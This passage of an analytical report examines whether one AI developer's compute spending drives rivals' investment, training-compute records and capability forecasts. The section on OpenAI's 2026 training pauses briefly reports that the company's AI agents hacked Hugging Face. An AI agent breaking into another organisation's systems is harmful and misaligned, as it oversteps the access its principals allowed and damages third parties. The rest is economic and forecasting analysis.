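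Competition can also change how firms use their resources without changing how much they have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed. Similarly, a developer might respond to a rival's larger training run by moving chips from other work to training rather than ordering more.

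### ChatGPT and the investment boom

One developer's influence on the whole sector was probably greatest in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold the following year, according to Epoch AI. After ChatGPT's success, builders also redesigned and enlarged a site in Abilene, Texas, that was originally meant for cryptocurrency mining and became the flagship of OpenAI's Stargate project, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

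OpenAI's own use of chips can't directly account for this boom. Epoch AI finds that the world added 2.7 times as much AI computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Together with the tripling of the total stock in 2025, this implies that the world had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2023. OpenAI had 103,000 of these, or roughly 6%. When sales quadruple, three-quarters of the new level is growth, and most of that growth must have come from other buyers.

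ChatGPT showed those buyers how many people would use a chatbot and how much they might pay for it. In the contest above, this is like learning that the prize is $400 billion instead of $100 billion. ChatGPT also gave established companies such as Google reason to fear losing users. Both effects came from the product, and OpenAI could have achieved much the same with a smaller computing budget if ChatGPT had still worked well enough to attract its users.

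Another company might have released a similar chatbot if OpenAI had not, in which case OpenAI only brought the boom forward. Even that could matter a great deal, because if the stock of compute triples every year, starting six months earlier makes it about 1.7 times as large at every later date until growth slows. Nobody knows how much later the boom would have started without OpenAI.

ChatGPT's success is therefore weak evidence of what another $10 billion in spending by OpenAI would do in 2026. By then, every large technology company knew that demand for AI was strong. A new product or a sudden rise in revenue could still change their expectations, as Anthropic's rapid growth in early 2026 may have done. Rivals learn much less from an order for more chips, especially if they already expect it.

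### Executives' reasons for spending more

Executives have cited both competition and demand as reasons for their spending. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build AI at much lower cost, Microsoft and Meta executives defended their spending as crucial to staying competitive (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). This is fairly direct evidence of a positive r, though the executives were responding to investors' doubts and had reason to make the spending sound necessary.

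The reasons the companies gave in April 2026 had more to do with customers and costs. 劉, writing for the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was confident in the returns because of strong demand and improved efficiency. Meta attributed its higher spending forecast to more expensive components and data-centre construction. Alphabet raised its forecast to between $180 billion and $190 billion after its cloud business grew faster than expected. 劉 adds that the large companies generally considered investing too little riskier than investing too much, but this is the reporter's summary, not an executive's statement.

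Nadella has also given a reason to build less. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, he expects the building boom to produce an oversupply of computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and looks forward to renting capacity cheaply then. A company that expects its rivals to overbuild can save money by building less itself, which would make r negative.

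Strong demand and expensive memory would raise every company's spending even if each ignored the others. A rise in all their budgets in the same quarter is therefore weak evidence that one company led the others to spend more. In April, Amazon kept its 2026 plan at about $200 billion while Alphabet and Meta raised theirs. By late October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion. It may have been following its rivals, or it may have seen the same growth in demand a few months later.

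OpenAI's spending has also been too small for its effect to show up in the totals. Its reported cloud bill rose by $9.5 billion in 2025. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had each spent 30 cents more for every extra dollar from OpenAI, they would have added $11.4 billion between them. Their combined capex rose by about $169 billion that year, if it grew by the roughly 70% that Epoch AI estimates for the hyperscalers, so even this strong response would have made up only about 7% of the rise.

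Estimating r properly requires an event that changes one company's spending for reasons specific to that company, while general demand for AI stays the same. The closest examples are Microsoft's withdrawal from data-centre projects in 2025, OpenAI's change of plan in Abilene, and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026.

### Microsoft's withdrawal in 2025

In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects with 2 gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. That is slightly more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of that year. The analysts thought the main cause was Microsoft's decision not to support additional training for OpenAI. They also thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than its demand forecast required.

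Other companies took over some of the space. According to Babu and Lamba, TD Cowen's supply-chain checks indicated that Google was taking capacity abroad and Meta in the United States. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* gives the same account but notes that the analysts did not identify the leases. DCD (2025), a trade publication, instead places Meta's share in Europe. None of these articles says how many megawatts Google and Meta took. The evidence supports some backfill, but it could be anything from a small part of the 2 gigawatts to nearly all of it.

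Microsoft may never have committed to much of the 2 gigawatts. Bisnow describes the abandoned leases as pending, though Microsoft had also cancelled or deferred some existing ones. When TD Cowen reported a smaller withdrawal in February, Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities called it "business as usual" for a company of Microsoft's size, since many such leases are never signed. DCD notes that the larger March figure might have weakened his argument.

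Microsoft said it still planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. Alphabet had already announced a budget of $75 billion, and Meta had announced one of up to $65 billion. If all three kept to their plans, the move of leases from Microsoft to Google and Meta did not change any company's total spending. Google and Meta may have taken Microsoft's sites instead of others they would have leased.

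OpenAI did not spend less either. Microsoft had agreed to let it obtain extra capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI's total power capacity more than tripled in 2025. Microsoft's withdrawal is therefore an example of a cloud company no longer building for a developer that can turn to other suppliers. New tenants took the sites while demand was strong, but nobody had to replace OpenAI's demand for chips.

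### The Abilene expansion

The outcome was clearer a year later in Abilene, where OpenAI, Oracle and the builder Crusoe had discussed enlarging the campus from about 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that the talks collapsed in early March after disagreements over financing and changes in OpenAI's needs. The companies had never completed the expansion lease, according to Tom's Hardware, and work on the original eight buildings continued.

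Replacement tenants appeared almost at once. Meta considered leasing the site, and Nvidia helped connect it with Crusoe, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. By the end of March, Crusoe had announced that it would build two buildings there for Microsoft, along with a 900-megawatt power plant.

Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) expects the two buildings to open in September and November 2027, with 672 megawatts of computing equipment at a cost of $25.5 billion. They should hold Nvidia Rubin chips equivalent to about 1.48 million H100s, or 85% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Satellite images show that land clearing began in November 2025, four months before the talks collapsed, and continued in January. Microsoft therefore took over a project already under way, and most or all of the planned capacity should still be built.

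Microsoft fully replaced OpenAI's demand for the Abilene site, but the effect on the sector's total compute is unclear. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity in other locations. If it did, and Microsoft would not otherwise have built as much, the total may have risen. If Microsoft gave up another site to take Abilene, the total may have stayed the same. A large rise is unlikely because Rubin chips are in limited supply, and those that go to Abilene can't go to another data centre.

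Abilene and the 2025 leases are evidence about land, buildings and power. These are easy to pass from one company to another, because a tenant can install the chips it wants. They were also in short supply, so it isn't surprising that other companies wanted them.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, and said it would resume only when it had better safeguards. These decisions had little to do with the cost of compute or demand for AI, so they could have been a good test of how rivals respond to a developer that slows down.

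OpenAI's spending surged anyway in the second half of the year, according to a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources and relayed by Reuters (2026). OpenAI was on track to pay out $45 billion more than it received in 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027. It expected its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. Adding the shortfalls to revenue gives total outlays of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. These totals include salaries and other costs as well as compute, and they are rough because customers don't always pay in the year that OpenAI records the revenue.

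The pauses seem to have changed how OpenAI used its chips more than how many it paid for. It owes rent on most of its capacity whether the chips are training a model or idle. It could also have moved some of them to serving customers or to research that the pauses didn't cover. Its spending might have risen faster without the pauses, but two weeks is a small part of a year, and OpenAI would have ordered that autumn's capacity long in advance.

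Rivals show no clear sign of cutting back either. Between April and late October, Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans for 2026, and Meta raised the lower end of its range by $10 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast, at least partly because of late deliveries. Anthropic announced its $63 billion Broadcom deal in October. These changes rule out a large, immediate cut across the sector. A smaller response could have gone undetected, because the period includes several months before the pauses and companies decide most of a year's spending well in advance.

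### If a very large buyer defaulted

Neither Microsoft's withdrawal nor the change in Abilene seriously threatened the lenders' money. Microsoft mostly dropped leases that were still pending, OpenAI had never completed the Abilene lease, and other tenants with good credit wanted the space. But a default by a developer as large as OpenAI would stop payments on many existing contracts at once, including contracts for chips already running and half-finished buildings.

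OpenAI depends heavily on investors' confidence. It is projected to burn $85 billion in cash over 2026 and 2027, which it has to cover from savings or new funding. If its revenue only doubled in 2027, to $70 billion, and it still spent $145 billion, it would burn $75 billion that year instead of the projected $40 billion. Quartz notes that OpenAI doesn't have to share its finances with everyone, so some of its suppliers' lenders might learn of a shortfall late.

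As with any broken contract, planned construction would be much more vulnerable than chips already running. A supplier that owned a stake in the developer would lose the value of that stake and years of expected revenue. According to Lichtenberg, the BIS warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender, and that the engineering and construction firms at the end of the chain have weak finances.

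Forced sales of AI chips could spread losses to other companies. The chips have few uses outside AI, so lenders who seized and sold many of them would drive down the price. Chips that other companies had offered as security would lose value too, making it harder for those companies to borrow. *The AI investment race*, which uses a model calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, finds that these losses grow with debt, and that one firm's failure is more likely to spread when a few firms are at the centre of the financial network. No AI developer of OpenAI's size has yet defaulted.

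Suppose the sector invests $700 billion a year, including $140 billion for one developer. If the developer withdraws gradually and others take over $100 billion of its projects, total investment falls by $40 billion, about 0.3 times the developer's own cut. If it defaults instead, others might take over only $70 billion, and frightened lenders might force the rest of the sector to cut its own $560 billion by a fifth, or $112 billion. Total investment would then fall by $182 billion, 1.3 times the developer's cut. These amounts are invented, but they show that cuts at companies that lost nothing directly could reduce investment more than the projects that nobody takes over.

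The fall could be even larger if firms have overbuilt. If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, it would have to drop by a third to return to that level. The BIS seems to have become more worried during 2026. In January, its *Financing the AI boom* (2026) called the risks to financial stability moderate, though it said the boom depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. By June, the BIS's annual report warned that disappointing returns could turn the boom into "a protracted investment bust".

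If OpenAI failed, rich rivals such as Microsoft and Google could limit the damage by buying cheap capacity. How much they bought would depend on why OpenAI had failed. If its customers had moved to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more chips to serve them and might take over most of OpenAI's contracts. If customers had stopped paying for AI altogether, nobody would want the capacity. In that case, much of the fall in investment would have happened even if OpenAI had survived, and its default would have caused only the additional losses among lenders and suppliers.

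## Whether one developer sets the pace at the frontier

The sector's computing capacity is the sum of every developer's chips, so one developer's withdrawal lowers it unless others take that developer's place. The record for the largest training run is set by one organisation alone. If three developers' largest runs are 5 × 10^26, 4 × 10^26 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP, removing the first developer lowers the record to 4 × 10^26, and removing either of the others changes nothing. The third could triple its training compute without affecting the record. A developer with a small share of the world's chips can therefore raise the record a lot, while one with a large share may not raise it at all.

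The frontier can also mean the most capable models. In 2025 the largest known training run did not produce the best model, so a developer can lead in training compute without having the most capable model.

### How much of a fleet a record run needs

The earlier calculation of training compute also works in reverse, to find how many chips a run needs:

chips = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

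A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 97,000 H100e. This assumes 30% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 30% of an H100's peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. The table compares this and other cases with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

| Length of run | Utilisation | H100e needed | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
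| 30 days | 30% | 325,000 | 19% |
| 100 days | 20% | 146,000 | 8% |
| 100 days | 30% | 97,000 | 6% |
| 100 days | 40% | 73,000 | 4% |
| 180 days | 30% | 54,000 | 3% |

The middle row is close to the Grok 4 training run by xAI, now SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 102,500 chips running for 100 days. With total training compute of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this implies utilisation of about 29%. The estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on vague public statements by xAI. At rental prices, the run would have cost about $490 million, or 3% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025.

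By the end of 2025, all five of the largest developers had enough chips for a run of this size. The run would have taken up about 16% of SpaceXAI's fleet, the smallest of the five. If OpenAI had put half its fleet into one run for 100 days, it could have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4.

A developer can't always use its whole fleet this way, because chips in the same run exchange data constantly and usually have to be at one site or at closely linked sites. But one site was enough for a record run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a December 2025 finding that the largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. At that rate, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

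Developers can also set training compute records by training for longer on the same chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. That part of the growth needed no extra chips, though longer runs leave less chip time for other work.

### Who set the records

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Google passed this in December 2023 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. The next known record came from xAI, a company founded in 2023. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4, released that July, used slightly more.

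The last two known records thus belong to the developer with the smallest fleet of the five. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, nearly four times as many as it would take to complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 100 days, but it used most of its compute for other things. GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

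Grok 3, released 23 months after GPT-4, used 22 times as much training compute. This is a growth rate of five times a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020. Three developers in turn kept the record for training compute close to a steady trend.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, appear to have no reliable public compute estimates, so another developer may already have done a larger run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold each year, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by that September, or 12 times Grok 4's compute. Either some developer has done a much larger run than outsiders know about, or growth has slowed.

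A run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP would also need a far larger share of a developer's capacity. It would take about 1.1 million H100e for 100 days, nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and more than the whole fleet of either SpaceXAI or Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fleets have grown since then, but if record runs keep growing faster than fleets, total capacity will limit who can set the next record much more than it did in 2025.

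### Removing one developer at a time

One way to measure a developer's effect on the training compute record is to remove its models from the list and see how much later another developer reached the same level. The table does this using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the models' release or announcement dates. The last column also counts models whose estimates are within a factor of 2.2 of the record, which is the average error when Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores.

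| Developer removed | Record removed | Next developer to match it | Delay | Delay if near misses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, March 2023 | Google, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9 months | 8 months (Inflection-2) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, December 2023 | xAI, with Grok 3 | 14 months | 5 months (GPT-4o) |
| xAI | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, February 2025 | None known by September 2026 | At least 19 months | None known |
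| Anthropic or Meta | None | Not applicable | None | None |

Removing Anthropic or Meta doesn't change the record, because neither has held it in these estimates. Removing OpenAI delays GPT-4's level of training compute by most of a year but doesn't change any later record. The result for Google depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimates. GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is only a quarter below Gemini 1.0 Ultra's figure, so OpenAI may in fact have matched Google after five months.

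xAI seems to have had the largest effect, but this is also the least certain result. The closest estimate for another developer is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released three months after Grok 3. Epoch AI calls that figure speculative and thinks the true amount was probably between 0.5 and 2 × 10^26. Developers have also disclosed less about their recent models, which makes the gap after Grok 3 look longer than it may have been.

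The size of xAI's lead in training compute in early 2025 depends on the estimate used for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after xAI's Grok 3. Based on GPT-4.5's test scores, Epoch AI puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventh of Grok 3's. But elsewhere Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would put the two models' training compute much closer together. If the cost-based estimate is right, that period's compute record would have been only slightly lower without xAI, whereas the estimate from test scores puts xAI well ahead of every other developer with known figures.

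Even the better estimates are too rough to measure delays of a few months. In its main database of models, Epoch AI labels a record "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three. When the largest runs grow fivefold each year, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth, nearly as long as the delay the test finds for OpenAI. Release dates add error because developers hold finished models back for different lengths of time. For example, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 but didn't offer it to the public until February 2024.

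The test also assumes that rivals would have trained the same models on the same dates. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 had never appeared, Google might have trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra later or made it smaller, and OpenAI's absence would then have delayed the record by more than nine months. But if xAI had never existed, its investors, engineers and chips might have gone to another developer that wanted to train a very large model. Four records from three developers are too few to show which response is more common.

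### Why a larger budget doesn't fix the pace

A developer has to divide any additional compute among serving customers, experiments and final training runs. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D had taken a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Free access to Claude took up to another 7% in the later period, leaving at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

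Because of this difference, the two companies' R&D compute may be closer in size than their fleets. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's fleet was 68% as large as OpenAI's. If Anthropic used 52% to 66% of its chips for R&D, matching R&D's shares of its spending in the first halves of 2025 and 2026, it had 620,000 to 790,000 H100e for R&D. If OpenAI used half its fleet for R&D, it had about 870,000. Anthropic would then have had 71% to 90% as much R&D compute as OpenAI. The comparison is rough because it applies shares of spending to numbers of chips and counts Anthropic's internal use of Claude as R&D.

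Anthropic can also change the split between training and serving. It told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A chip used to train the next model therefore cannot serve a paying customer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving brought in almost $7 in revenue. A developer that urgently needed revenue would have a strong reason to use new chips for serving, in which case its largest training run might not grow at all.

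Denain and Wu find that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They match each company's reported spending to the models it released one quarter later, because firms pay for a model's R&D several months before its release. According to Epoch AI, experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, even counting inference.

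OpenAI's R&D compute was projected to cost about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. The 2025 sum would have paid for 18 training runs the size of Grok 4's, which cost an estimated $490 million. OpenAI could have afforded a record-sized run but apparently expected more from other uses of its chips. Experiments can also make a later large run more worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, developers need experiments to be sure they have the right methods before committing to a long run.

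#### Getting the same capability from less compute

GPT-5 is an example of a developer improving its best model with a smaller training run. A language model first learns to predict very large amounts of text, which is called pre-training. Post-training then improves its performance on particular tasks. Epoch AI estimates that most models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found better ways to post-train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. With these methods, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

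Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get similar results with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks, and it excludes the experiments needed to make the methods work. With experiments included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

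OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it chose a smaller one because the larger run would have required more experiments, training data and time. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at coding. If this account is right, competition made OpenAI's training run smaller, which suggests that a rival's success can speed up releases while slowing the growth of the largest runs.

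This way of saving compute has a limit. If post-training starts at 1% of total training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, it matches pre-training after eight months. Tripling post-training from there would double the model's total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction because there is no estimate of the model's training compute.

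Running models has also become cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 while its serving costs rose only 2.3-fold, though Tom's Hardware suggests that a chip shortage also held those costs down. Savings like these let a developer serve more customers without taking chips from research. They also weaken the link between spending and the frontier, because two developers with the same budget may be able to put very different amounts of compute into their next models.

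### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of a model's ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, scored 148.8. xAI's Grok 4, released a month later, scored 147.4 despite having the largest known training run. GPT-5, released in August, scored 150.0 with far less training compute. The uncertainty ranges for o3-pro and Grok 4 overlap, so Grok 4 may have been as good as o3-pro, but the size of its training run clearly didn't give xAI a large lead. Transformer reports that some people blame this on xAI lacking algorithmic improvements that other developers had made.

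Epoch AI finds that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest known training run in that period used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. A capability forecast based only on the largest runs would have missed most of the leading models.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had 162, so Anthropic was ahead until Astra came out. OpenAI had led with GPT-5 in August 2025, so the lead changed hands at least twice in about a year. A two-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the 2025 scores, which spanned five points or more for Grok 4 and o3-pro.

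Which developer leads also depends on the task. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Anthropic therefore still had the best model that September for a company that wanted to automate programming.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best models by months. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. It also found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, but that figure covers a single field, so it doesn't show that the overall gap has widened. Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

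Short lags between developers limit how long one can stay ahead, but they don't show that the others would have progressed as fast without the leader. Followers can copy published methods, hire the leader's staff or train on its models' answers. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. DeepSeek built R1 by post-training its existing V3 model, so it didn't need a new large pre-training run. DeepSeek might well have taken longer if OpenAI hadn't shown that the approach worked.

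OpenAI may therefore have changed the pace of the whole field with o1 without setting a record for training compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four capability measures it examined, driven by reasoning models. As with ChatGPT, OpenAI influenced the field mainly through what it demonstrated.

### How many others are close behind

Losing the leading developer matters less if several others are training on nearly the same scale. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. They first project total AI compute, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year. They then assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same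 pattern as in 2017 to 2023.

Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35. The result depends a good deal on the share of the year's training compute that goes into the largest run, which they vary from 5% to 50%. At most two developers can train on that scale if the share is 50%, and up to twenty can if it is 5%. The share has varied widely, from 46% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023, their figures give 37%.

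Epoch AI expects fewer models at this scale. Its median projection is that 11 models in 2030 will have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, based on the number growing 11% a year. At that rate, there would have been six or seven in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's median. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a new record on a benchmark, and it doesn't count post-trained versions of the same model separately.

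The number of developers is lower still. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed five models from that year with estimated training compute at least a tenth of Grok 3's: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. They came from four developers. Epoch AI had no estimate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google may have been a fifth.

A model within a factor of ten of the record can also be well behind it. If a developer's largest training run uses a tenth of the record compute, and the developer increases that fivefold a year, it will take about 17 months to reach the current record. Starting from a third of the record, it will take about eight months. Even with 15 models within a factor of ten of the record, one developer could be far ahead of the rest.

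Whether rivals stay close will depend partly on cost. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the hardware for the largest training run costs about $200 billion by 2030. Few developers could pay for that, or persuade a cloud company to build it for them, so one developer's budget could affect the record much more than it did when xAI trained Grok 4. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion, only one or two developers keep spending that much, and three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. If one of those developers cut back, there might be nobody ready to replace it. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, but investors fund so many developers that 56 models are within a factor of ten, and losing one developer would probably delay the record much less.

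## Forecasting the sector from one developer's spending plan

OpenAI's compute figures are more detailed than its rivals', so forecasters may be tempted to use them to represent the whole field. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used them in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to forecast the length of tasks that AI agents will be able to complete. Their measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The tasks are mostly in software. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

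### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ is how much additional experiments help. The exponent β is larger when new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers, on the assumption that compute for experiments, rather than labour, limits progress.

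Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, algorithms therefore grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. Combining this with the first equation gives:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total:

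growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

These are logarithmic growth rates, so a developer that goes from quadrupling its compute every year to doubling it has halved its growth rate. OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon both grew steadily over the period, which in this model is possible only if ε was constant. If ε stays constant, as the authors expect, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

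They estimate ε at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. If R&D compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows 3.4 times a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR observed. If R&D compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains would depend more on algorithmic progress if companies cut investment sharply. In Whitfill and colleagues' more pessimistic model, algorithmic progress also slows, because developers have less compute for the experiments that improve algorithms.

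### A check on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among AI models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured Llama directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

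They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had little data for its size. The researchers then replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same training error, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

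This is reasonable support for a constant ε across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the second equation, because the algorithms within a family are the same by design. A curve with diminishing returns fits the data slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972, and under that curve OpenAI's projected slowdown delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

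The model also estimates that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 3.5 per year. That agrees with earlier research, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

### The forecast to 2030 and beyond

The forecast's estimates of OpenAI's past R&D spending come from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Converting those dollars into FLOP required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. Future spending follows OpenAI's own projection to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and is assumed to keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In the forecast, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

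With this slowdown, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the required growth has to happen after 2028.

Each milestone in the model corresponds, in effect, to an amount of R&D compute. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that take people about three hours. A working month of 167 hours is 56 times as long, which at a multiplier of 0.89 requires roughly 90 times as much R&D compute. If compute quadruples every year, that increase takes a little over three years. The blog post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that frontier training systems will grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year once budgets stop rising, because only the price-performance of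 chips would still improve. At that rate, the same increase would take more than 13 years.

The later dates are therefore very sensitive to changes in OpenAI's plan, such as the February 2026 cut to its spending target. If a revision doubles OpenAI's R&D compute, a milestone arrives six months earlier when compute is quadrupling every year, but two years earlier when compute is growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. The authors call their scenario "primarily illustrative" and provide an online tool for trying other spending plans.

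Even if the plan proves accurate, progress may not slow as soon as the model implies. In the model, progress slows within months of compute growth slowing. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects a delay of two or three years, partly because developers take time to learn how to use the compute they already have.

### From OpenAI to the whole field

Whitfill and colleagues chose OpenAI because it had the most data on both compute and time horizons. They did not need to show that OpenAI's pace determines that of other developers, but anyone who reads their dates as a forecast for AI in general has to assume that it largely does.

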